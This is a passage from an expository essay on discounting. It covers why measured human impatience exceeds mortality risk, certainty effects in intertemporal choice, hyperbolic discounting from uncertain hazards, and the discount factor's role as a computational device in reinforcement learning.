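Measured discount rates are usually much higher than the risk of dying predicts. Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality predicts rates between ten and a hundred times too small. Mell, Baumard and André cite data with an even larger gap in *Time is money* (2019). In a study of 53 countries, people valued a payment due in a year at roughly half of the same payment now, but their average risk of dying within the year was 0.148 per cent. Someone who discounted only for that risk would value 100 in a year at about 99.85 today. Mortality accounted for about 0.13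 per cent of the discounting.

So fear of dying before the money comes can't explain much of people's impatience over a year. The rest isn't necessarily a preference for getting utility sooner, because these studies mostly measure choices about money. People may want money early because it can earn interest or because they doubt that a later payment will arrive.

Mell and colleagues add another reason that involves no risk. People can use resources to become more productive or safer, so they lose those benefits while they wait. For example, someone who sleeps on the street and needs money for a room loses a night indoors for every day they wait. In Mell and colleagues' model, each additional unit of such resources helps less than the one before, so people who have little lose the most by waiting. A poor person may therefore look very impatient in an experiment without expecting to die soon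 or caring less about later happiness.

Uncertainty about how a reward will grow can have a large effect too. In one of Tannira and Bettencourt's models, a person should wait as long as

g − ησ²/2

is greater than the discount rate, where g is the reward's average growth rate, σ is its volatility and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2 and a volatility of 30 per cent a year, the second term is 9 per cent a year. An observer who ignored it would overestimate the person's discount rate by nine percentage points, many times more than the annual death rate of most working-age adults. More generally, Tannira and Bettencourt show that slow growth in a reward looks the same as fast discounting, and they recommend that experimenters measure growth, volatility and spoilage separately from hazards.

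They suggest that these effects together explain the gap between mortality and measured impatience. This is plausible, but they do not estimate how much each effect contributes in real people, so some of the gap could still be pure time preference.

Mortality matters more for decisions later in life. Tannira and Bettencourt also model when a worker should retire, using mortality as the only discount rate. The best age in their model is between 62 and 67, close to when Americans actually retire. By then wages are growing so slowly that even a small risk of death can outweigh the gain from waiting. But the model requires a death rate of about 0.7 per cent a year at 65, whereas life tables give between 1 and 1.6 per cent.

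### Adding risk to a choice between sooner and later

Psychologists and economists have also tried to separate the two motives by changing the chance that a payment arrives. In *Immediacy and Certainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Keren and Roelofsma (1995) gave six groups of people a choice between 100 guilders and 110 guilders four weeks later. The 100 guilders would come immediately for three groups and in 26 weeks for the other three. The chance of payment was the same for both options but differed between groups. The table gives the share who chose the 100 guilders.

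| Chance of payment | 100 now, or 110 in 4 weeks | 100 in 26 weeks, or 110 in 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 54% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 33% |

When payment was certain, people were much more impatient about a four-week wait that started now than about one that started in half a year. The difference almost disappeared when there was only a 50% chance of payment.

Neither A nor B would behave like this. A compares 100 with 110 multiplied by its chance of surviving four weeks, and B compares 100 with 110 multiplied by its discount for four weeks. Halving the chance of payment halves both values, so the ranking stays the same. Keren and Roelofsma tentatively concluded that immediate rewards are attractive because they are certain.

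Weber and Chapman replicated the result in 2005. Epper and Fehr-Duda's *Risk in Time* also lists experiments by Stevenson in 1992 and by Ahlbrecht and Weber in 1997 in which people were more patient about risky payments than certain ones.

Halevy proposed an explanation in 2008. He assumed that people attach some risk to every delay, even when the experimenter promises that payment is certain, and that they give extra weight to outcomes that are truly certain. Only an immediate payment can be certain in this sense. In his model, the weight of utility at delay t is

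D(t) = βᵗ × g((1−r)ᵗ)

where β is the usual preference for sooner, r is the chance of stopping in each period, and g is a function that distorts probabilities. It leaves 0 and 1 as they are but lowers the probabilities in between.

To see how this works, take a person with no preference for sooner (β = 1) who thinks that there is a 1 per cent chance each week of losing the payment. Suppose g(p) = p/(3−2p), so a 90 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.75 and an even chance a weight of 0.25. The person multiplies the experimenter's stated chance by their own estimate of the chance that the payment will survive the delay, and then applies g. If they value money in proportion to its amount, the options are worth:

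| Choice | 100 guilders | 110 guilders four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Now, payment certain | 100.0 | 97.9 |
| Now, 0.9 chance of payment | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Now, 0.5 chance of payment | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| In 26 weeks, payment certain | 52.7 | 53.5 |

The person takes 100 guilders now when it is certain, is nearly indifferent when the chance of getting it is 0.9, and waits in the other two cases. These choices are close to the pattern in the experiment, although the person has no preference for sooner and believes the risk is constant.

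If Halevy is right, someone's γ can be a poor guide to their beliefs even when a belief is the only reason they discount. In the example, a certain promise of payment in four weeks gets a weight of 0.89. An observer who assumed expected utility would infer a risk of 2.9 per cent a week, almost three times what the person believes. Halevy's model also allows β to be below 1, so it explains why people are especially impatient about the present without ruling out a steady preference for sooner. In Keren and Roelofsma's experiment, between 25 and 37 per cent of people still chose the earlier payment when both payments were at least half a year away. Their choices could reflect a steady preference for sooner or a belief that even a four-week delay carries a large risk.

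### The dispute over certainty

Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, tested these ideas with real money. They asked 80 students to divide 100 tokens between a payment in a week and one four or eight weeks after that. Each token was worth 20 cents in the later payment and between 14 and 20 cents in the sooner one. Each student made 84 such decisions, under six combinations of risk, and the experimenters carried out one decision, chosen at random. They delivered every payment to the student's campus mailbox, and in a companion survey all 80 respondents said they expected to receive their money.

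Discounted expected utility, which both A and B follow, implies that students should divide their tokens the same way whether both payments are certain or each has an even chance of being paid. But 85 per cent of the students broke this rule, and on average those students broke it in more than 80 per cent of the decisions where they could.

Andreoni and Sprenger also found evidence against Halevy's explanation. When tokens were worth the same at both dates, students put more into the sooner payment if both payments were certain than if both were risky. When waiting paid well, they put less into the sooner payment if both were certain than if both were risky. If people were only distorting probabilities, the distortion should have pushed them towards the same date whatever the reward for waiting.

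In other rounds only one payment was certain. Students shifted about 15 per cent of their budget towards the certain payment when it was the sooner one, and about 16 per cent when it was the later one, compared with rounds in which both chances were half as large. Every payment was at least a week away, so a preference for immediate rewards can't explain this. Andreoni and Sprenger suggest that people have a direct preference for certainty. When every payment was risky, the students behaved much as the standard theory predicts.

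Other economists questioned whether the design had produced the result. In a comment also titled *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, Cheung (2015) reports that the effect disappeared when people chose from a list of prices instead of dividing a budget, and halved when a single lottery decided both payments. Andreoni and Sprenger had used a separate lottery for each payment, which gave students a reason to spread their tokens. A student who put every token into one payment had a one-in-two chance of earning nothing from the tokens, compared with one in four for a student who split them.

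The students' choices fit Cheung's objection. They put all their tokens on one date in about 81 per cent of decisions when both payments were certain, but in only 26 per cent when both were risky. Another comment, *Risk preferences may be time preferences*, argues that the results are fully consistent with discounted expected utility if one drops Andreoni and Sprenger's assumption that students spent the money on the date they received it.

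In their reply, *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* (2015), Andreoni and Sprenger maintain that payment risk can look like a special preference for the present. Cheung's results weaken their evidence for a direct preference for certainty, but don't affect Keren and Roelofsma's finding, because people in that experiment chose a single payment and couldn't spread their risk.

Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, points out another weakness of Keren and Roelofsma's experiment, which is that the money was hypothetical. The same is true of Weber and Chapman's replication. Reddinger instead had people divide a tedious task, counting zeros in strings of digits, between a Wednesday and the Wednesday after. They chose on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday, just before the work began. From the difference, Reddinger estimated the weight people gave to everything in the future relative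 to the present, apart from ordinary discounting. The weight was 0.895 when each choice had a 10 per cent chance of taking effect and 0.281 when the choice was certain to.

The experiment therefore supports the idea that people are most impatient when a reward or cost is both immediate and certain. The size of the effect needs replication, because the estimate of 0.281 is far below the averages of 0.90 to 0.99 that Reddinger cites from a meta-analysis of similar tasks.

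None of these experiments directly measures whether people believe that delay is risky. *Evidence for Implicit Risk* (2015) comes a little closer. Participants chose larger, later rewards more often when they learned about the delay before the uncertainty than when they learned about the uncertainty first. The paper's model of how people might combine delay with risk reproduces this pattern, but an effect of order is only indirect evidence of what people believe.

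### What choices can identify

An observer has to find the value of γ before asking what it represents, and can't always infer that value from choices. Daljord, Nekipelov and Park (2019), in *A Simple and Robust Estimator for Discount Factors*, study decisions about when to end something, such as when a borrower stops paying a mortgage. In the standard model of such decisions, any γ can fit the data if the observer can also choose the utility function.

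Suppose a borrower's choices show that paying for another month is worth 4 more than defaulting, and that the future this payment secures is worth 10 before discounting. An immediate loss of 5 from paying with γ = 0.9 explains these choices as well as a loss of 1 with γ = 0.5, because −5 + 0.9 × 10 and −1 + 0.5 × 10 both equal 4.

Daljord and colleagues get around this by assuming that the immediate utility of a choice stays the same between two periods while the value of the future changes. Suppose that a month later the future is worth 9, and the borrower's choices show that paying is worth 3.1 more than defaulting. If the cost hasn't changed, γ must be 0.9, since −5 + 0.9 × 9 = 3.1, whereas γ = 0.5 would give 3.5. The estimate of γ is the change in the value of paying divided by the change in the value of the future, or 0.9/1 = 0.9.

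This method estimates γ but doesn't split it into preference and belief. If borrowers also think they might lose the house for a reason the model leaves out, their doubt lowers the estimated γ just as impatience would. More choices between dated payments won't separate the two, because every such choice depends only on the product βs.

An observer can separate the two by using choices that β and s affect differently, such as an offer to make the next continuation certain, or choices made after s changes but β does not. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 is told that its chance of stopping is 1 per cent, and believes it. Its β is then its new γ divided by 0.99. If the new γ is 0.99, β is 1 and the agent has no preference for sooner. If the new γ is 0.9405, β is 0.95, so all of the agent's earlier discounting was preference. If the new γ is 0.96, β is about 0.97.

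It is difficult to separate a belief about stopping from a preference for sooner in people. They may not believe what the experimenter tells them, and events that change their risk of death, such as a war or an illness, also change their income and what they enjoy. Official death rates can't show what people believe either, and someone who wrongly expects to die young will still act on that expectation.

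Some choices may reflect confusion about the question rather than a stable preference or a belief. Enke and Graeber (2021) found that people's discount rates fall more steeply with delay when the decision is more complex, and that people who were nervous about making a mistake were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. If someone's γ changes when the question gets harder or an expert gives an opinion, the experiment may have partly measured that confusion.

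## Discounting when the chance of stopping is unknown or changing

A chance of stopping produces the weights γᵗ only if the agent expects the same chance in every future period, given that it survives until then. Agents seldom have reason to expect this. A new machine may have a hidden fault, an animal gets weaker with age, and someone who moves to an unfamiliar city doesn't know how dangerous it is.

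A constant discount factor can still be correct when the risk is unknown. Suppose a coin toss at the start of every year decides whether that year's chance of stopping is 10 per cent or 1 per cent. The agent never knows the coming year's risk, but its chance of surviving any year is 0.945, the average of 0.9 and 0.99, so γ = 0.945 gives exactly the right weights. If there is only one toss and the result holds for good, no constant γ gives the right weights, because each year of survival is then evidence of a low risk, as with AIXI.

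### Two possible risks

Take an agent whose yearly chance of stopping is permanently 10 per cent or permanently 1 per cent, and who thinks the two equally likely. Its chance of lasting t years is

D(t) = ½ × 0.9ᵗ + ½ × 0.99ᵗ

This is 0.945 for one year, 0.627 for ten and 0.605 for eleven. So at year 0 the agent multiplies by 0.945 for the first year of delay, but by 0.605/0.627, or 0.965, for the eleventh.

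Suppose ten years have passed and the agent is still running. The chance of this was 0.349 if the risk is 10 per cent and 0.904 if it is 1 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the lower risk is now 0.904/(0.349 + 0.904), or 0.72. The agent's factor for the next year is 0.72 × 0.99 + 0.28 × 0.9 = 0.965, the same factor it used for that year at the start.

| Years from the start | Probability of the 1% risk, if still running | Factor for the next year | Weight at year 0 | Weight with a constant γ of 0.945 |
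|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.945 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.965 | 0.627 | 0.568 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.978 | 0.470 | 0.323 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.989 | 0.305 | 0.059 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.183 | 0.003 |

At year 0, the agent prefers a reward of 100 now to 104 in a year, because the later reward is worth only 98.3 to it. But it prefers 104 in eleven years to 100 in ten, because at year 0 these are worth 62.9 and 62.7. After ten years, the 104 is worth 100.4, so the agent still prefers to wait. It would switch to the 100 only if it failed to learn from having survived and kept using its year-0 discount factor of 0.945 for the next year.

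Halevy proves that an agent has no reason to depart from its original plan, whatever the pattern of risk, if it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and any separate preference for sooner is exponential. The result extends a theorem that Robert Strotz proved for agents whose lifespan is certain.

The unknown risk also makes information valuable. If the agent receives 1 per year, its expected total is 10 under the higher risk and 100 under the lower one, so 55 on average. It should therefore refuse an offer of 30 at once in exchange for the stream. If an inspection could first reveal the risk, the agent would take the 30 in the bad case and keep the stream in the good case, for an average of 65, so the inspection is worth up to 10. An agent with a constant γ of 0.945 values the stream at only 18, so it would take the 30 and place no value on the inspection.

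### A whole range of risks

The same averaging works when the agent gives some probability to every possible risk. It is easier in continuous time, where a constant hazard λ gives a chance e^(−λt) of lasting until t, and γ = e^(−λ) for a period of length 1. A common choice for beliefs about λ is the Gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ)

Here α and β set the distribution's shape and scale, and this β is unrelated to the preference for sooner. The mean hazard is α/β. For the same mean, a larger α means the agent is more certain of its hazard.

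To find the chance of lasting until t, multiply the density by e^(−λt) and add up over all values of λ. The multiplication turns e^(−βλ) into e^(−(β+t)λ), so the result is another Gamma density with β + t in place of β, apart from a constant. The constant is (β/(β+t))^α, and the chance of surviving is therefore

D(t) = 1/(1 + t/β)^α

With α = 1, the discount function is the hyperbola 1/(1 + t/β), which psychologists often fit to the choices of people and animals. If the agent survives until t, its beliefs about λ follow the new Gamma density, so its expected hazard is α/(β+t). If α = 1 and β = 20, the expected hazard is 5 per cent a year at first and 2.5 per cent after 20 years. A reward 100 years away gets a weight of 1/6, compared with 0.007 for an agent that is certain of a 5 per cent hazard.

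Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used this argument to explain why experimental subjects discount long delays less steeply than short ones. They might be responding sensibly to a constant hazard whose size they don't know. If so, a hyperbolic discount function is compatible with interpreting discounting as a response to the chance of stopping, and a constant γ is the special case in which the agent is certain of its hazard rate.

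Weitzman's *Gamma Discounting* (2001) applied the same average to disagreement among economists. The title refers to the Gamma distribution, not the factor γ. Weitzman asked 2,160 economists what rate to use to weigh long-term costs and benefits. Chambers and Echenique's *On multiple discount rates* reports that the mean answer was 3.96 per cent and the standard deviation 2.94 percentage points. A Gamma distribution with this mean and standard deviation has an α of about 1.8 and a β of about 46. The effective rate starts at 3.96 per cent and falls to about 1.2 per cent after 100 years and 0.7 per cent after 200. A benefit 200 years away gets about 130 times the weight it would get at a constant 3.96 per cent.

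The two averages have the same form but different justifications. Surviving is evidence of a low hazard, but the passage of time is not evidence that the economists who favoured low rates were right. If a government averaged the same opinions again in 100 years, it would start at 3.96 per cent for a year in which it had planned to use 1.2 per cent. Halevy notes that Weitzman's framework leads to inconsistent choices and credits the point to Omar Azfar.

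Gollier (2016) raises a further objection in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, showing that no discounted expected utility social preference supports the rule in general, although Britain, France and Norway use it for long-term policy. Weitzman's *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* (2009) combines his original approach with a model of economic growth and gives more weight to futures in which extra consumption would do more good. Neither version is a theory of stopping, so Weitzman's declining rates don't support the stopping reading.

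### Ageing and other changes in risk

An agent that survives learns to expect a lower hazard, but ageing raises its actual hazard. In Tannira and Bettencourt's retirement model, the death rate rises nearly sixfold between ages 65 and 85, to 4.3 per cent a year. A 40-year-old who discounts only for death should use an annual discount factor of about 0.999 for the coming year and 0.96 for the year after their 85th birthday. Their discount rate is therefore higher for distant years than for near ones, which is the reverse of hyperbolic discounting.

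Halevy argues that learning can outweigh ageing. In his model, a person's hazard is λe^(ct), where c is the rate at which the risk grows with age and λ is a personal frailty that the person doesn't know. If beliefs about λ follow a Gamma distribution, the expected hazard of someone who has survived until t is

αe^(ct) / (β + (e^(ct) − 1)/c)

This falls over time if c is less than 1/β. When α = 1, the condition means that the person's expected hazard at the start is greater than c.

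Human mortality doesn't come close to meeting this condition. Tannira and Bettencourt's curve has c = 0.09, so a person with α = 1 would have to begin by expecting a death rate above 9 per cent a year. Someone who began by expecting 0.2 per cent would need an α below about 0.02, which means believing that they are almost certainly close to immortal but have a small chance of being extremely frail. Halevy cites surveys in which people judge their chance of reaching a given age quite accurately but overestimate their chance of surviving from that age to an older one. This fits his model, but people may instead be too optimistic about old age.

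In Halevy's formula, learning and ageing cancel out if c is exactly 1/β, and the expected hazard then stays at αc forever. A constant γ is correct in this case, even though the agent doesn't know its risk and the risk keeps rising. So the stopping reading requires the agent's expected risk, given survival, to be the same at every date, but the risk itself doesn't have to be constant or known. Ageing and learning would balance like this only by coincidence, though.

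A constant γ also fails when the agent's state or actions affect its risk, as with the safe and risky jobs. The agent then has no reason to take an action that only makes it safer, such as a robot giving up one step's reward to recharge a battery that might otherwise fail. Letting the factor vary with the state again solves the problem, and some axioms for choice under risk also allow this.

Biologists already separate risks in this way. In one of Tannira and Bettencourt's models, an animal that matures later has more offspring at a time but may die before it matures. The best age to mature depends on the juvenile death rate and the growth of the population, but not on the adult death rate, which doesn't affect the chance of surviving to maturity.

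### Rewards that disappear

An agent may also discount a reward because the reward might disappear while the agent is still alive. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat them first, so the bird should discount the berries by the chance that the crows will arrive. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of an animal that raids another's food store and a borrower who fails to repay a loan.

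With such losses, different rewards need different discount factors. If the bird has a 0.99 chance of surviving the day and the berries have an independent 0.9 chance of lasting the day, the bird should use 0.891 for the berries and 0.99 for food that nothing else can take. A single γ would be wrong for at least one of them. The berries' factor still represents a belief, but it differs from the stopping reading's belief about the end of the bird's whole stream of utility, because a bird that loses its berries can look for worms.

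People have a similar reason to discount promises. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) treat a lack of credibility as decay in the promised payoff, on top of any pure time preference. Halevy gives a simple case in which some promises are good and the rest are worthless. Suppose one promise in ten is worthless. A reward of 100 now is better than a promise of 110 in a year, which is worth 99 on average. But if the same person promises either 100 in ten years or 110 in eleven, both promises carry the same risk, and the later one is better because it is worth 99 and the earlier one 90. If the person does offer the 100 after ten years, the promise was evidently good, so it is still better to wait for the 110.

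Halevy also cites a 1956 experiment by Alvin Mahrer in which children chose delayed rewards more often after the experimenters had strengthened their trust in the person making the promise. The children's life expectancy hadn't changed, so at least some of their impatience must have come from doubt that they would get the reward.

### Uncertainty about when a reward will come

These models explain why people are more patient about distant choices, but not why they change their minds. Dasgupta and Maskin take an example from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. As 1 April approaches, they want to put the work off.

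Dasgupta and Maskin are right that Sozou's model can't produce the reversal. They also say it predicts that the agent would become more determined to do the work early, which isn't quite right. As in the example with two risks, the agent's ranking shouldn't change at all, because it already took its future learning into account in February.

Their own explanation is that a reward may come earlier than expected. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and will probably ripen on day 5, and a separate bush of blackberries is worth 12.5 and will probably ripen on day 10. The crows arrive at a constant rate of 0.1 per day, and each bush has an 8 per cent chance of ripening during each day before its expected date. The bird can watch only one bush. On day 0, waiting for the blackberries is worth 7.2 and waiting for the raspberries is worth 6.8, partly because the blackberries have more days on which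 they could ripen early.

If neither bush has ripened by day 4, much of that advantage has gone. The raspberries are almost due and are worth 9.1, while the blackberries are worth 8.7. A bird that can choose again should now switch to the raspberries. It gains by switching, so it would have no reason on day 0 to prevent itself from switching later.

But people and animals sometimes restrict their own later choices. In experiments by Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green, pigeons could peck a key that stopped them from switching later to a smaller, earlier reward. Few used it often at first, and most of those that later used it regularly had often switched in earlier rounds. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave pigeons urges suited to food that may come early. In the laboratory food never comes early, so the urge to switch misleads them, and with experience they learn to block it.

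This account fits the experiments, but Dasgupta and Maskin didn't measure how often food comes early in the wild, and they acknowledge that a proper test would require studying the decisions a species typically faces. If they are right, the pigeon's impatience, like that of the animal whose predators disappeared, has outlasted the conditions that produced it, and the pigeon would have a reason to disregard the urge in the laboratory if it could reflect on it.

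### Learning programs with uncertain hazards

The usual reinforcement learning methods need a constant γ, because they calculate the value of one state from γ times the value of the next. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) implemented hyperbolic discounting by treating the hyperbola as a weighted average of exponential functions. For a fixed policy, the hyperbolic value is then the same weighted average of the values for each γ, so their program learned values for many γs at once and combined them.

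They first tested it in a small environment called Pathworld. The agent chooses one of several paths, where path number i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i. Each trial has a constant but hidden risk of dying at each step, which averages about 5 per cent across trials. The hyperbolic agent's estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the most accurate agent with a single γ. An agent with γ = 0.975 still chose the best path but misjudged the value of others. For example, the path that takes 100 steps to reach a reward of 10 is worth 1.67 given the hidden risk, but discounting with γ = 0.975 gives 0.80.

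The hyperbolic agent's advantage depended on roughly correct beliefs about the risk. When the agent assumed half the true average hazard, its error was 0.814, higher than the error for the best single γ. When the risks came from a uniform distribution with the same average, its error was 0.235, only slightly lower than the 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

Fedus and colleagues then tested the hyperbolic agent on 19 Atari games, and it beat a strong standard program on 14 of them. But a version that learned values for many γs and acted on the values for only one did about as well. The improvement came from the extra learning rather than from hyperbolic choice, and the extra learning seems to have helped the program represent the game. This isn't surprising, because Fedus and colleagues expect hyperbolic discounting to help only if the hazard is uncertain and the agent must choose between small early rewards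 and large late ones.

Their agent also ignored how long it had survived. With the discount function 1/(1+t), the factor for the next step should rise from 0.5 at the start to 0.91 after nine steps, but the agent used 0.5 at every step. Schultheis and colleagues corrected this in 2022 by making the value of a state also depend on the time elapsed. They derived the equation for the best policy in continuous time and used a neural network to solve it in two simulated problems. If beliefs about the hazard follow a Gamma distribution with an α of 1 or less, the expected total can be infinite. They also showed how to infer the parameters of an agent's discount function from its decisions.

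*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) applies the same correction to Atari games. Its program also learns values for many γs, but it changes the weights as time passes. If γᵢ starts with weight wᵢ, its weight at time t is wᵢγᵢᵗ/D(t). This is Bayes' rule. With factors of 0.9 and 0.99 and equal starting weights, the weight on 0.99 after ten steps is 0.72. The program did better than one like that of Fedus and colleagues on 39 of 50 games, with an average improvement of 39.89 per cent and a median of 18.14 per cent. It also did considerably better than a version that was given the time but didn't use it to adjust the weights. Both programs discounted hyperbolically, so the experiment measures the benefit of adjusting the weights, not whether hyperbolic discounting is better than a constant γ.

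Moghimi and colleagues also let the programmer choose the agent's discount function and its attitude to risk separately. They tested two discount functions with three degrees of risk aversion in a small grid with six possible goals, and each of the six combinations produced a different best plan. Compared with exponential discounting at γ = 0.8, hyperbolic discounting made the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer goal and both risk-averse agents choose a more distant one.

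The separation makes sense if the discount function expresses a preference. If the function represents the chance of stopping, the separation is the mistake Su and colleagues warned of, because the program applies risk aversion to a total it has already discounted.

### When a constant γ is close enough

A constant γ can be a good enough approximation when an agent knows its risk fairly well, as with a machine of a type that engineers have used for years. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that the Gamma average approaches the exponential as the spread of possible hazards shrinks. If the mean hazard is 5 per cent and the standard deviation is half a percentage point, the correct weight at 100 years is 0.0076, compared with 0.0067 for a constant hazard of 5 per cent. If the standard deviation is also 5 points, the correct weight is 0.167, about 25 times the constant-hazard weight.

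A constant γ also works well when all the consequences come soon. In the example with two risks, γ = 0.945 gives a weight of 0.754 at five years, close to the correct 0.771. At ten years the weight is about 9 per cent too low, and at 100 years it is too low by a factor of more than 50. Choosing a different γ only moves the error to other years. For example, γ = 0.982 gives the correct life expectancy of 55 years, but its weight at ten years is 0.83 instead of 0.63.

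The agent could instead use a single γ and revise it as evidence comes in, starting at 0.945 and moving to 0.965 after ten years of survival. This gives the right factor for each coming year, but it makes long-term plans unreliable. At year 0 the agent would plan to take 100 in year 10 over 104 in year 11, because it discounts the later reward by an extra factor of 0.945. In year 10 it would use 0.965 and prefer the 104. It could have predicted at the start that surviving would make it more patient, and by then it might already have paid to guarantee the earlier reward.

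## Discounting as a means of computation

Programmers often set γ without any belief about the chance of stopping. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, writes that the discount factor should ideally come from the task. In practice, people who train neural networks by reinforcement learning often lower it to get more stable results, even when the task involves no discounting. Dewanto and Gallagher call such a γ artificial because it belongs to the method, not the problem. An artificial γ should therefore be judged by how well the resulting policy does at the original, undiscounted task.

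### What a lower γ makes easier

Suppose a machine will run forever and can earn either 1 or 2 per step. Without discounting, both totals are infinite, so comparing them gives no reason to choose 2 per step. With γ = 0.99, the totals are 100 and 200.

Discounting also guarantees that the usual solution method works. The method starts with a guess v(s) at the value of each state s. It then replaces every guess with the best available sum of the immediate reward and γ times the expected guess for the next state. This step is the Bellman update, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, and Tv stands for the guesses after one round of it. If v and w are two different sets of guesses, then in every state

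|Tv(s) − Tw(s)| ≤ the maximum over actions of γ Σ p(s′) |v(s′) − w(s′)|

≤ γ × the largest gap between v and w in any state.

The first line holds because the rewards are the same for both sets and the best entries of two lists can't differ by more than the largest difference between matching entries. The second line holds because an average is never greater than the largest number in it.

If w is set to the true values, which the update doesn't change, the inequality shows that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting the error to 1 per cent of its original size takes at most 44 rounds with γ = 0.9, 459 with γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 with γ = 0.999. At γ = 1 the inequality no longer guarantees that the error shrinks, and Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the method may never converge.

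A lower γ also makes estimates less noisy. If each reward has an independent random error with a variance of 1, the variance of the discounted sum is 1/(1−γ²), which is about 5 for γ = 0.9 and 50 for γ = 0.99. Simulations can also be shorter. If no reward is larger than 1, the rewards from step t onwards add at most γᵗ/(1−γ), so a simulation accurate to within 0.01 needs 66 steps with γ = 0.9 and 917 with γ = 0.99. The disadvantage is bias, because the agent gets an accurate estimate of a sum that leaves out most of the distant future.

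### Errors in a learned model

An agent that has to learn how its environment works will get some of the probabilities wrong, and small errors compound over a long plan. Suppose that later rewards count as much as sooner ones, and an agent can take a reward of 2 now or follow a 50-step path to a reward of 20. Its true chance of staying on the path is 0.95 per step, so the path is worth 0.95⁵⁰ × 20, or about 1.5. From limited data the agent estimates the chance at 0.99, which makes the path seem worth 12.1. If it plans with γ = 0.95, the path's estimated value falls to 0.9 and the agent correctly takes the 2.

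If the agent had underestimated its chance of staying on the path, discounting would have made the error worse. But an agent picks whatever looks best, so it is more likely to act on an overestimate than an underestimate.

Lowering γ changes the problem, which introduces some error, but it can reduce the errors in the agent's estimated values by more. Dewanto and Gallagher credit an early version of this argument to Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer, who made it in 2008 for tasks in which rewards are rare. In 2015, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues used learning theory in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* to explain why a horizon shorter than the true one can give a better policy when the agent estimates its model from data.

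For a given set of rewards, a planner can choose only from the policies that are best under at least one possible set of transition probabilities. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) estimates that the number of such policies grows gradually with γ. A planner with a low γ therefore has fewer chances to pick a policy that suits only the errors in its model. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, intermediate values of γ worked best, and the best value rose as the model became more accurate.

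Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly what a lower γ does to a common learning rule. A regulariser is a penalty that discourages a program from fitting the noise in its data. Suppose the task has a γ of 0.99 but the program learns with 0.9. After each step it adjusts its estimate V of the state it has just left, in proportion to

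r + 0.9V′ − V

where r is the reward and V′ is the estimate for the next state. Multiplying by 1.1 gives

1.1r + 0.99V′ − V − 0.1V.

Apart from the rescaled reward and step size, this is the rule for γ = 0.99 with an extra term, −0.1V, which pulls the estimate towards zero. A penalty of 0.05V² has the same effect.

Amit and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each a grid of 16 squares. When data were scarce, learning with a lower γ gave better estimates of the values for γ = 0.99. Keeping γ at 0.99 and adding an ordinary penalty on the size of the estimates helped about as much, so the improvement in these worlds didn't require giving less weight to later rewards. The improvement was largest when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent moved slowly from one part of the grid to another, which made a short sample unrepresentative.

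These results also suggest a way to recognise a γ that is only a computing device. The best value of such a γ rises as the agent gathers data about its environment, even if the agent's preferences and estimated chance of stopping stay the same.

### When the discounted plan misses the goal

Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, give an example in which discounting defeats the purpose of the task. A robot starts at position 0 on a line and has to reach position 5, where the task ends. It can step left or right, and a step from position x costs x + 1. There is a wall at 0, so a step left from there leaves the robot in place. Walking straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Pushing against the wall costs 1 per step, so doing it forever costs an infinite amount.

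With γ = 0.9, however, pushing against the wall forever has a discounted cost of 10, and walking to the goal has a discounted cost of 1 + 1.8 + 2.43 + 2.92 + 3.28, or about 11.4, so the best discounted plan is to keep pushing against the wall. The robot goes to the goal only if γ is above about 0.916.

Pushing against the wall would be the better plan if the robot really had a 10 per cent chance of breaking down after every step and breaking down carried no penalty, but without that risk it is a mistake.

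Georgiev and colleagues prove that whenever a robot can reach its goal at a finite cost but could also go round in a loop, some combination of step costs and discount factor makes the loop the plan with the lowest discounted cost. They call discounting a "mathematical hack". A discount factor close to 1 may avoid the problem, but they don't think designers should rely on finding one.

For some tasks, we can calculate how close to 1 the discount factor γ must be. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, consider tasks with a single reward at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. If every run lasts exactly H steps, discounting multiplies every policy's chance of success by γᴴ, so the ranking stays the same. If runs can end early, quick successes count for more than slow ones. Suppose one policy always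 succeeds after 100 steps and another succeeds half the time after 10 steps. With γ = 0.99, their discounted values are 0.37 and 0.45, so the agent chooses the less reliable policy.

A success within H steps keeps at least γᴴ of its value. The discounted value of a policy is therefore within ξ of its true chance of success if

γ ≥ (1−ξ)^(1/H).

For ξ = 0.01 and H = 100, γ must be about 0.9999. With that γ, a single agent that maximises the discounted value has a chance of success within 0.01 of the best possible. But as Adalat and colleagues note, the total in such tasks is finite anyway, so the designer can set γ to 1 instead. The bound doesn't apply to endless tasks or to tasks with rewards or costs along the way, such as the robot's walk.

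### Doing without γ

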